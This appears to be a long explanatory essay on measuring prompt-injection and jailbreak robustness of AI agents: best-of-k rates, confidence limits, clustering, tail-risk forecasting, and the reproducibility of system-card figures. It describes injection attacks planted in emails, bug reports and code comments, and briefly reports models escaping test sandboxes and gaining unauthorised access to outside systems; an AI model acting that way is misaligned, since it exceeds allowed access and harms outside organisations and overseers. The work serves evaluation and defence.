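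CAISI's result has a simpler explanation, because CAISI repeated each attack. If, for illustration, the attack success rates on the five tasks were 95%, 90%, 90%, 10% and 0%, the average would be 57%. After 25 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be nearly 100% on each of the first three tasks, 93% on the fourth and zero on the fifth, for an average of 79%. The average rises no further because extra attempts add little where attacks nearly always succeed and nothing where they never do. The tester therefore has to estimate the k-attempt rate for each scenario before averaging.

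### Estimating the rate from recorded runs

Suppose a tester runs one scenario n times and sees c successes. The obvious method is to use c/n as p in the formula. One success in ten runs then gives a five-attempt rate of 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

A better method asks how often a random choice of k from the n recorded runs would include at least one success:

k-attempt rate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For one success in ten runs and k = 5, the answer is exactly 50%, since half of the possible choices include the successful run. Over many repetitions of the test, this second estimate is right on average, while the first is too low.

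The two ways of averaging give very different curves for the computer-use test. This calculation treats the 200 attempts in each scenario as interchangeable, which is only roughly true for an attacker that adapts.

| Attempts per scenario | Scenario by scenario, then averaged | Formula applied to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% |
| 50 | 7% | 24% |
| 200 | 7% | 66% |

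The counting method needs at least k recorded runs, so 100 runs cannot give a 1,000-attempt rate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to extrapolate. They assume that the success probabilities of different harmful requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and fit its shape to the recorded runs. If Rₙ is the measured share of requests broken within n attempts, the predicted share within N attempts is

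1 − (1 − Rₙ) × (n/N)ᵃ,

where a comes from the fitted curve and is small when many requests have success probabilities close to zero. With R₁₀₀ = 50% and a = 0.4, for example, the predicted 1,000-attempt rate is about 80%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks of two older chat models, with 159 harmful requests and 100 attempts per request. Their predictions of the 1,000-attempt rate were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The simple formula, applied request by request, was off by 12.04 points, largely because it gives a zero chance of success to any request that failed all 100 times.

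The same experiments show why results at one attempt budget can't represent results at every budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly altered letters did worse on the first try than one that used a specially trained model. The random attack took the lead at 15 attempts, and by 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained-model attack.

The extrapolation is reliable only if the assumed curve fits the data, and *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single beta curve fits badly when many cases never fail. This problem seems to apply to the computer-use test, where 13 of 14 scenarios were unbroken. Agents also cost more to run than chatbots, so testers will often have too few runs to check the fit.

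### The best of 392 answers

Unequal numbers of attempts also spoiled a jailbreak comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. One method scored 0.89 on the best of 392 answers, eight at each of 49 settings that control the model's randomness. The rival method scored 0.31 on a single answer, after 500 steps spent refining its attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have let the rival use 392 of those 500 intermediate versions.

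The original paper had attributed the model's vulnerability to the settings themselves. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers to each of 100 requests at every setting. The single-answer success rate stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as randomness increased.

As with the Claude Code refusals, very different patterns can produce the same average. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average success rate is 20% and the best-of-49 rate is also 20%. If every request succeeds a fifth of the time, the average is the same but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. More randomness moved the model part of the way from the first case towards the second, because many requests that had almost no chance of succeeding now had a small one.

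Anyone who reports a best-of-k result should also report the result of sending the plain request k times. Plain requests repeated 50 times reached 0.83 in Chouldechova and colleagues' test, so a jailbreak that scores 0.85 with 50 tries may have added almost nothing to the effect of repetition. In an injection test, the equivalent baseline is a simple planted instruction, repeated as often as the sophisticated attack.

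### What zero failures can prove

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the browser test with auto mode on. To find out how high the true rate could still be, suppose that a share p of all such scenarios can be broken. The chance that n independently chosen scenarios all hold is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

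A true rate above the limit would produce a clean result less than one time in twenty.

| Independent scenarios, none broken | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For 129 scenarios the limit is 2.3%. The attacker made ten attempts on each, and treating all 1,290 as independent would lower the limit to 0.23%, which is too optimistic because the ten attempts on a scenario share the same task and environment. If every attack on a vulnerable scenario succeeds, ten attempts provide no more information than one. The limit for a single attempt is between the two figures, depending on how strongly the outcomes within a scenario are correlated, and only the 2.3% limit holds without further assumptions.

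Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. A tester can repeat one scenario 3,000 times to support a claim about that scenario, but a claim about email attacks in general needs something like 3,000 different scenarios, far more than most harnesses contain.

The developer of the email assistant wanted to claim that an attacker succeeds in fewer than 2% of scenarios. Even if the attacker had failed in all 40 scenarios tested, the true rate could still have been 7%. To support the claim, the developer would need 149 scenarios with no successful attack, or 236 with one. The developer should choose the number before starting, because someone who adds scenarios until the result looks good enough will reach the target by luck too often.

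### Intervals for small samples

When some attacks succeed, testers usually want a range with lower and upper bounds. If the test were repeated many times, the procedure used to calculate a 95% confidence interval would produce a range containing the true rate 95% of the time. The most common procedure uses the measured rate r plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples follow a bell-shaped normal curve.

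When no attack succeeds (r = 0), the standard error is zero, so the confidence interval has zero width and the tester appears to have proved that the system is invulnerable. Bootstrapping, which resamples the recorded results at random, has the same flaw because resampling a list of failed attacks never produces a successful one.

The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error at each possible true rate, not at the measured one. It keeps every rate p for which

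|r − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of the normal curve. It excludes a possible true rate only if that rate would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, less than 2.5% of the time.

| Scenarios broken | Normal interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 129 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 2.9% | 0% to 2.8% |
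| 1 of 14 | −6% to 21% | 1% to 31% | 0.2% to 34% |
| 1 of 40 | −2% to 7% | 0.4% to 13% | 0.1% to 13% |
| 14 of 40 | 20% to 50% | 22% to 50% | 21% to 52% |

(The limits for 0 of 129 are higher than the 2.3% above because these intervals allow 2.5% for error at each end, while the earlier limit put the whole 5% at the top.)

The three methods nearly agree on 14 of 40, but for rare failures the normal interval includes impossible negative rates and its upper limit is far too low. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small tests with known true rates to measure how often each method's interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which starts by treating all rates as equally likely and updates on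 the results. Clopper-Pearson guarantees its stated coverage but is usually wider than necessary, which is tolerable for a safety claim.

### Scenarios that resemble each other

All of these intervals assume independent results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that this assumption can make the standard error much too small when results come in related groups, or clusters. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. On a maths test with the same questions in several languages, it was almost twice the independent estimate.

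Repeated attempts on one scenario form a cluster too. Miller averages the repeated answers to each question, then calculates the standard error from those averages. In the computer-use test, treating Opus 5's 2,800 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. Using the 14 scenario rates, one of 7.5% and 13 of zero, gives 0.54 points, almost four times as much. That is as large as the measured rate, so the test gives at best a rough idea of the attempt rate.

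Different scenarios can also be related. AgentDojo's 629 cases contain only 27 attacker goals, so an agent that happens to resist one goal will do well in many cases. A careful tester would cluster the results by goal, and perhaps also by user task.

Like the normal interval, Miller's method gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters, as Bowyer and colleagues found in small simulated tests. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution, was reliable at every sample size they tried. Miller's method suits tests with hundreds of clusters, but most published agent tests have between 14 and 129 scenarios.

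Clustering also affects how a tester should spend a fixed budget. The variance of the average rate is

(V + W/K) / n,

where n is the number of scenarios, K is the number of runs on each, V is the variance between scenarios, and W is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. Extra runs reduce only the second term. In an example of Miller's, where scores vary widely between questions, going from one run to four halves the variance, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of scenarios always halves it. For an average rate, 280 scenarios with ten attempts each are therefore much better than 14 with 200. The tester still needs many attempts per scenario to see what a persistent attacker could do.

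Some testers try to reduce the noise by lowering the model's randomness. Miller advises against this because it changes the system under test and can increase the variance between questions.

### Comparing two systems

In the computer-use test, attackers broke four of 14 scenarios against Claude Mythos 5 and one against Opus 5. If the two models were equally vulnerable and five scenarios were broken in total, a gap at least this large would occur about a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence of which is safer. With thinking off, Opus 5's attack success rate was 0.39% without the probes and 0.43% with them, a difference of one success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic calls noise.

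Testers can learn more from the same number of runs by comparing the two systems scenario by scenario. Suppose attackers break 14 of 40 scenarios against version 4 of the email assistant and 8 of 40 against version 5. The normal-approximation interval for the improvement, calculated from the totals alone, runs from −4 to 34 percentage points, so version 5 might be worse.

If all eight scenarios that broke version 5 also broke version 4, the versions differ in six scenarios, and version 5 did better in all six. Two equally good systems would produce such a one-sided split about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But the totals would be the same if ten scenarios broke only version 4, four broke only version 5, and four broke both. A split at least as uneven as ten to four would happen by chance about 18% of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the developer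 publishes the result for each scenario.

Pairing helps because the same scenarios tend to be difficult for both systems, and that shared difficulty cancels out in the difference between their scores. In Miller's example, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores cuts the variance of the difference by half according to the paper's formula, although the paper gives the reduction as a third. Bowyer and colleagues agree that pairing is worthwhile but again recommend Bayesian intervals for small samples.

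Detecting small improvements still takes a large test. By Miller's formula with the corrected variance, a test needs about 730 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, even with pairing. By the same method, distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 scenarios per system without pairing. Much of the progress companies report between releases at these low rates is too small for a 40-scenario test to detect.

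### Forecasting rare failures

A product that handles a million emails a day will have failures far too rare to appear in any of these tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a small sample. A request that has never produced a harmful answer may still have some chance of doing so. They estimate that chance for each request in the sample and examine how the highest estimates grow as the sample gets larger.

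Let q(n) be the failure probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one request in 100 has a failure probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has one above 1%, so −log q(n) has fallen by a third. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, q(n) is about 5% for one request in 10,000 and 13% for one in 100,000. The developer could then predict that some users will make a request that fails about one time in eight, without having seen such a request.

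Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce harmful output. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem but too rough to certify a system as safe. Most of the forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate without generating any answers, whereas a tester of agents has to run the whole task repeatedly to estimate each probability.

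The method assumes that requests in real use come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the model would violate this assumption, and they didn't test such a shift. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI bring the sample closer to real use by taking conversations from an earlier model's users and having the new model write the next reply. They report that, for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed substantially, this predicts rates after release better than their baselines do. But past conversations can't include attacks that people will invent for the new model.

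Later work supports the premise that tests can miss rare failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to small open models 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once at its most predictable setting, and to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 tries. Judge errors may have inflated the second figure. Over 10,000 tries, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would report at least one harmful answer for 63% of requests that the model always answered safely.

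Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure such rates with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outside testers can use it only on open models. It may also work less well for agents, because the weights become erratic over a long series of actions.

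They also found that rewording a request, even with no intention of attacking the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, which weakens the case for relying on any one estimate.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only the model's answers. They split a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If 10% of prompts reach a first level of severity, 10% of those reach a second, and half of those reach the target, the probability of the target is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5%. At each step, the method generates new prompts similar to those that got furthest, so it can reach rare behaviour with as few as 200 evaluations. They tested it on excessively long and repetitive answers, not on attacks. To use this method, a harness would have to record how far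 each attack got, since a yes-or-no result provides no intermediate steps.

The probability also applies only to the artificial distribution of prompts that the method defines. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading it as an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Attacks that nobody has tried

A confidence interval accounts for random variation in which scenarios the tester sampled from a larger population and in how the model behaved on each run. It doesn't account for the judge's mistakes or for attacks outside that population. Running a known attack 3,000 more times narrows the interval around that attack's success rate but provides no information about techniques nobody has thought of yet.

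CAISI's new attacks raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. More runs of the old attacks would only have confirmed the 11%. More recently, in July, Gray Swan's coding attacker succeeded on 0.56% of its 8,000 attempts against Claude Opus 5. Even an uncertainty interval that allowed for the worst possible clustering would have had an upper limit of about 10%, yet a stronger version of the attacker later succeeded on 90.93% of its attempts.

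## Making a result repeatable

Anthropic's earlier system card for Opus 5 reported that attacks in coding succeeded on 0.56% of attempts. The September card, which also tests a stronger attacker, reports 2.68% for the original one. The two cards were published less than six weeks apart and used the same number of scenarios and attempts. Anyone who wants to rely on either figure needs to know why they differ, and the published tables don't explain the difference.

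### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Testers use "repeatable" for three different requirements. An exact rerun with the tester's own files must produce the same score. An independent replication, in which another team follows the published description, must produce a similar rate. A robust conclusion must still hold in a different harness, even if the rates there differ.

Opus 5 and most other leading models are hosted, meaning they run on the developer's servers. Testers can't rerun a hosted agent exactly, because one randomly chosen word early in a task can lead to a different tool call and a different ending. Turning the randomness down doesn't fully solve this, because rounding differences on the servers can still change a word. Liu and Han's reruns showed that task outcomes can change even when the scaffold stays the same. So testers can demand an exact match only from the parts that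 don't involve the model, such as the starting state of the environment or a program that scores saved logs. They can get much closer to an exact rerun with an open model on their own computers.

Independent replication is realistic, provided the two teams agree beforehand how close their results must be to count as a match. Attackers broke the email assistant in 14 of 40 scenarios. A second team testing 40 new scenarios of the same kind could see attackers break it in anywhere from about 6 to 22 of them without contradicting the first result.

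The second team also needs access to the same system, which may not stay available. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, lists earlier announcements about Fable 5 becoming unavailable, its return, and an update to its biology safeguards that made false alarms much rarer. Someone who tested Fable 5 before and after that update would have tested two different systems under the same model name.

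For a hosted model, a robust conclusion is probably the most useful of the three, because it can still be true after the provider changes or withdraws the tested system.

### Claude Opus 5 in July and September

The table compares Opus 5's results in Anthropic's July card with those in its September card. The probes and auto mode were off in all the injection tests shown.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
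|---|---|---|
| Coding, with thinking | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 2.68%, 27 of 40 |
| Coding, labelled "without thinking" | 0.41%, 8 of 40 | 3.61%, 29 of 40 |
| Desktop, with thinking | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 |
| Desktop, labelled "without thinking" | 0.39%, 1 of 14 | 3.57%, 4 of 14 |
| Browser, with thinking | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 2.09%, 7 of 110 |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |
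| Malicious Claude Code runs refused | 89.00% | 83.6% |
| Malicious computer-use tasks refused | 93.75% | 93.75% |

The September card discloses several changes. The clearest involves a mistake in the runs labelled "without thinking", in which the model was supposed to act without first writing out its reasoning. Gray Swan discovered that the Claude 5 models had been able to think in those runs. The API, which programs use to send requests to the model, had started to turn thinking on whenever a request didn't mention the setting.

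The two rows labelled "without thinking" therefore report results from different configurations. The mistake was hard to see in July, when the desktop rates were 0.54% and 0.39% and thinking seemed to make little difference. With the correct setting, attacks succeeded about 20 times as often without thinking as with it. But the mistake affected only runs with that label, so it can't explain the rise from 0.56% to 2.68%.

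The second disclosed change is the fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on, so in September the older model answered 57% of the coding requests sent to Opus 5. It would be natural to blame the older model for the higher rate, since the same attacker had succeeded on 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 in July. Mixing the two July rates in September's proportions gives

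0.57 × 7.03% + 0.43 × 0.56% ≈ 4.2%,

which is well above the 2.68% that Gray Swan measured. The classifiers don't pick requests at random, so this simple sum was never likely to be exact. Anthropic says that the fallback explains almost all of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in this test, but it gives no cause for Opus 5's own rise since July. The new rule also means that Gray Swan can no longer repeat the July test as it was.

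Gray Swan's benchmark grew as well, from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. If every scenario counts equally and the rate on the original 28 was still 2.0%, the nine new ones would need an average rate of

(37 × 4.8% − 28 × 2.0%) / 9 ≈ 13.5%

to bring the total to 4.8%. That is possible, but the card doesn't give separate rates for old and new scenarios. Anthropic does report that the fallback made no noticeable difference on this benchmark for Fable 5.1. One of the 1,653 runs that went to a fallback model ended in a successful attack, as did four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. It gives no such split for Opus 5.

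The card doesn't specify which evaluation updates caused the fall in refusals, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If the prompts and everything else had stayed the same, two sets of 610 independent runs would show a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

The unchanged result in the last row of the table isn't strong evidence of repeatability either. The refusal rates for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 on the same computer-use tasks also match the July figures to the second decimal place. Because the models answer partly at random, three exact matches would be very unlikely if the tests had been rerun, so Anthropic probably carried the old results forward. That is a sensible way to save money when a test hasn't changed, but the table should mark which results are new, since a reader may otherwise count one measurement as two.

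### Which conclusions survived

Although the rates moved, some of the conclusions a reader might have drawn in July still held in September.

| Conclusion from the July card | July | September | Still true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes stop more than half of the successful coding attacks on Opus 5 | 0.56% falls to 0.18% | 2.68% falls to 0.39% | Yes |
| Auto mode stops every browser attack on Opus 5 | 0 of 129 scenarios broken | 0 of 110 | Yes |
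| Opus 5 refuses malicious Claude Code requests less often than Sonnet 5 | 89.00% against 92.37% | 83.6% against 90.7% | Yes |
| Opus 5 is nearly as hard to attack in coding as Sonnet 5 | 0.56% against 0.31% | 2.68% against 0.3% | No |
| Thinking makes little difference to Opus 5 on the desktop | 0.54% with, 0.39% without | 0.18% with, 3.57% without | No |

The claim about probes doesn't extend to the desktop. There, probes cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 with thinking from 0.54% to 0.25% in July. In September the rate was 0.18% both with and without probes, but only five attempts had succeeded without them.

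In September, Sonnet 5 also failed less often on permitted Claude Code runs (one in 32, down from one in 12 in July) and still refused more malicious runs than Opus 5. A company that had rejected it as too cautious for security work might now choose it, even though the model itself had probably not changed.

Comparing models within one edition of a test is usually safer than comparing them across editions. Anthropic's September 22 card for Opus 5.5 reports that the new model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. If both models faced the same edition, that conclusion doesn't depend on whether 0.56% or 2.68% is the better estimate for Opus 5. A reader who compared the Opus 5.5 results with those in the July card could reach a quite different conclusion.

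### Recording what actually ran

A product name identifies very little of the system under test. For the email assistant, the developer would need at least this record:

| Part of the test | What to record | What can change under the same name |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Full identifier, provider, and the date and time of each run | The provider updates the model or its servers |
| Settings | Every value, including those left at their defaults | The provider changes a default |
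| Scaffold and tools | Exact versions, tool descriptions and standing instructions | An update asks for approval of fewer actions |
| Safeguards and fallbacks | Which were on, and which model answered each request | A classifier flags more requests |
| Environment | The exact software image and starting data | A new software package breaks a tool |
| Attacks | Version of the attack set, or of the attacker and its training | The owner adds harder scenarios |
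| Success check | Version of the program, or the judge model and its prompt | A new judge reads borderline cases differently |
| Random seeds | The seeds for every random choice the harness makes | The harness picks different attacks |

A random seed is a starting number that makes a program repeat the same series of random choices. It can fix the order of the scenarios, which attacks the harness draws from a larger set, and some of an automated attacker's choices. It usually can't fix the replies of a hosted model.

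Defaults are easy to miss because they don't appear in the tester's code. Testers are safer setting every value explicitly, then checking the response to see what the provider did. In the July tests, explicitly turning thinking off in the request would have avoided the problem. A harness could also raise an error whenever a run labelled "without thinking" returns any reasoning.

A model's fallbacks can depend on how it is accessed. According to Anthropic, most Claude applications automatically send requests flagged for cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology to Opus 5, but API customers have to set up the fallback themselves. Two teams could therefore both report testing Fable 5.2 with its standard safeguards and still have measured different systems. The log should name both the model the harness requested and the model that replied.

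Scores listed under the same benchmark name can come from different tasks. The same page lists 76.3% for Claude Mythos 5.2 on CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, in the same row as 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but according to a footnote, the two companies' scores come from different tasks.

The record can contain mistakes too. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 system card in June, Anthropic corrected the effort level (how much work the model puts into an answer) at which Fable 5 had done best on the Vending-Bench benchmark. The first version listed "max effort" instead of "high effort", so anyone who tried to repeat the result from it would have used the wrong setting. The card opens with a dated list of corrections, so a reader can tell which version an earlier comparison used.

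### Why each run needs its own record

Readers of a summary table can't recount the results in a different way. For example, Opus 5's published refusal rate in July was 89.00%. With 61 malicious prompts and ten runs of each, there should have been 610 runs. But 542 refusals would give 88.85% and 543 would give 89.02%, so no whole number of refusals gives the published rate. Some runs may have crashed and been dropped, or Anthropic may have averaged them differently. The discrepancy is tiny, but an outsider can't tell which runs the figure covers. Outsiders also can't check whether the lower rate in September came from a few prompts that Opus 5 had stopped refusing or from small changes across many.

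With a log of every run, a reader could answer both questions. The tester could also use the log to correct results later, by rescoring old runs after fixing a bug in the success check, or by removing faulty scenarios and recalculating the rate. When a benchmark grows, anyone with the log can calculate the new model's rate on the old scenarios alone. Anthropic could separate the attacks that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from those that succeeded against its fallback model only because somebody had recorded which model answered each request.

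Results can be rescored only if the log contains whatever the success check needs. Suppose the developer of the email assistant learns that the check missed private messages copied into calendar invitations. A corrected check can find those copies if the harness saved the final state of the calendar after each run. Otherwise, the developer has to run all the attacks again, perhaps on a model that has since changed.

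Logs can't provide results for a condition that nobody tested. The model was thinking in the July runs labelled "without thinking". Those runs can be relabelled, but Gray Swan had to do new runs to test the model without thinking.

Testers can also search stored logs for problems that nobody had in mind during the test. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw. The models then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days later, describes how the company searched its own records after the disclosure. It found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's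 systems. A table of scores from the same tests would not have revealed these cases, because a hacking test counts the challenges that the model solved.

The usual objection to publishing logs is that they contain working attacks, private data or the answers to the test. A good compromise is to publish one row per attempt, without the logged text. Each row would give the scenario, a code for the attack, the model requested, the model that answered, the settings, the outcome, and whether an alarm sounded. The coding test would produce a file of 8,000 rows for each configuration, small enough to open in a spreadsheet. Outsiders could then recalculate almost every rate, though they would still have to trust the tester's verdict on each run.

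### What open tools can fix in place

Software containers solve much of the problem of a changing environment. A container image packages an operating system's files with the programs and data that the test needs, so two teams can start from identical copies. The tester should record the image's digest and not only its name, because the image's owner can give the same name to a newer image. The digest is a short code calculated from the image's contents, so it changes if any file changes.

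An image doesn't freeze what the agent downloads during the run. If the agent installs a package from the internet, it gets the version available that day unless the harness supplies a saved copy. The date of the run can also change the result. A bakery invoice due in July 2026 looks overdue in December, and a careful agent might query it for that reason alone. The harness can avoid this by setting a simulated date in the environment.

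Inspect, UK AISI's open framework, can run an agent's tools inside containers and saves a log of each evaluation. A tester can apply a revised success check to these logs without calling the model again. The collection of tests built for Inspect includes *CodeIPI*, which gives a coding agent a legitimate bug to fix and hides malicious instructions in places like a bug report, a code comment or a README. It scores whether the agent resisted the attack, detected it and fixed the bug. Any team with access to the same model can run the same test files, which removes many accidental differences between harnesses.

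Sharing files can also spread mistakes. If a success check wrongly counts a harmless command as an attack, every team that uses it will get a similarly inaccurate rate. Agreement between two runs of *CodeIPI* is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between *CodeIPI* and a harness that another team built from scratch.

A tester who can't publish the logs can instead publish a digest of each run's log with the results. If somebody later questions a result, an auditor can read the private log, recalculate its digest and confirm that nobody has edited the file since publication. Because each run has its own digest, the tester can show the auditor one log without revealing the others.

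A digest can't show that the set of logs is complete. A tester could run 60 scenarios and publish digests for the 40 with the best results. To rule this out, the tester can publish the list of scenarios and the number of runs before starting, or perhaps a digest of both if the scenarios have to stay secret.

### Did the model change, or the test?

When a hosted model's rate moves, the tester can look for the cause by running a second model whose weights can't change. An open model on the tester's own computer works well for this. The developer of the email assistant might run both systems through the harness in March and again in June:

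| Scenarios broken | March | June, if the assistant changed | June, if the test became harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | 14 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Open model, same files | 20 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

If the open model's rate barely changes, the most likely cause is a change to the assistant, its provider's defaults or its safeguards. If both rates rise together, the developer should look at the attacks, the environment and the success check first. The method isn't conclusive, because a change to the test can affect one model more than another, and with 40 scenarios a small shift may be noise.

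When testers plan to change a test, they can run the old and new editions on the same system in the same week to see how much of any difference in results comes from the change. For Opus 5, that would have meant reporting September's result on the original 28 scenarios next to the result on all 37.

Sonnet 5 could have served as the control in September, since no fallback model answered any of its coding requests, but Anthropic may well have reprinted its July results. Its desktop results with thinking are identical in the two cards, at 2.25% without probes and 1.46% with them, which would require exactly 63 and exactly 41 successes out of 2,800 attempts both times. Its coding results with thinking also match, with a rate of 0.3% and 7 of 40 scenarios broken in both cards. This match would suggest that the coding test had not become harder, and that the cause of Opus 5's rise lay in the system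 around the model, but only if Anthropic had rerun the test on Sonnet 5.

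## What a published methodology has to report

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell why attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded more often in September than in July, although a few extra lines in the two cards might have settled it. Most of what a reader needs would fit in ten rows:

| Item | Minimum to report | Wrong conclusion a reader could draw without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and threat model | The harm, the attacker and the limit to be tested | "Resists injection" covers attackers nobody tested |
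| System under test | Model, scaffold, settings, safeguards and fallbacks | The product fails as often as the bare model |
| Environment and exposure | Tasks, tools, where the attacker can write, and how often the agent read the attack | The agent resisted attacks it never saw |
| Attacks | Who or what wrote them, against which model, and how many tries per scenario | A good score on old attacks predicts the score on new ones |
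| Success check | The rule, and how often it misses or invents a success | A difference between judges is a difference between agents |
| Detection, prevention and false alarms | All three, with safeguards on and off | The safeguard deserves credit for attacks the model would have ignored |
| Counts and intervals | Successes, attempts, scenarios, and an interval that allows for repeats | No successes in 14 scenarios means no risk |
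| Versions and logs | Exact versions, dates, and one row per attempt | The model changed, when in fact the test did |
| Exclusions | Every dropped run or scenario, with the reason | The rate includes the cases that the tester removed |
| Who ran and paid | Tester, funder, and who could stop publication | The tester had no stake in the result |

Testers must set the limit in the first row before the test starts, or no result can count as a failure. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises this problem with the biology tests in Anthropic's November card for those models. Anthropic judged that the scores had risen but were still below its next threshold, and Mowshowitz asks what higher score would have crossed it. If a report gives only an attack success rate and calls the model robust, readers likewise can't tell what rate would have counted as a failure.

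### A complete report on one agent

The email assistant failed its earlier test badly, with 14 of 40 scenarios broken. Suppose that the developer has since rebuilt it and hired an outside company to test version 6. The full report could look like this:

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Claim and threat model | An outsider who knows the product but not its standing instructions can send up to 15 emails. This attacker gets private message contents out of the account in fewer than 2% of scenarios. |
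| System under test | Version 6, default settings, both safeguards on, no fallback model |
| Environment and exposure | Simulated mailbox, calendar and file store. The assistant read the planted text in 4,410 of 4,500 attempts. |
| Attacks | An automated attacker that revises each email after seeing what the assistant did. It practised on 60 other scenarios against version 5. |
| Success check | A program searches everything that leaves the account for private text. It caught 196 of 200 staged leaks, and people confirmed every success it reported. |
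| Prevention | Safeguards on: 2 of 4,500 attempts succeeded, both in the same scenario (1 of 300). Safeguards off: 41 of 300 scenarios broken. |
| Detection and false alarms | Alarm in 3,960 of 4,500 attempts. Of the two successes, one set off a late alarm and one set off none. False alarms in 6 of 1,000 harmless tasks, 972 of which the assistant completed. |
| Limits at 95% confidence | Scenarios broken: at most 1.6%. False alarms: 0.3% to 1.3%. Harmless tasks completed: 96.0% to 98.1%. |
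| Versions and logs | Runs from November 3 to 14, 2026. One row per attempt is public, and an auditor can read the full logs. |
| Exclusions | 12 of 312 scenarios dropped before the attacks, because the assistant could not finish the user's task. 37 crashed attempts rerun. |
| Who ran and paid | An outside company, for a fixed fee from the developer, which could correct facts but could not stop publication |

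The claim holds, since even the upper limit of 1.6% is below 2%. But the report has enough detail for a sceptic to raise two objections, which would be impossible if the testers had reported only that 99.7% of scenarios held. First, if a later version can finish the 12 tasks that the testers dropped, and attackers break all 12, the count becomes 13 of 312, or 4.2%, and the claim is false. Second, staged leaks may be easier to spot than real ones, in which case the success check misses more than the 2% measured.

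### Anthropic's September card

The prompt injection section of Anthropic's September card reports much of what the table lists. It describes the attacker for each test, gives the number of scenarios and attempts, and separates results with and without safeguards. It also states how often a fallback model answered and discloses the error in the earlier "without thinking" runs. In the browser test, a program checks whether the attack succeeded, and the model always encounters the attack.

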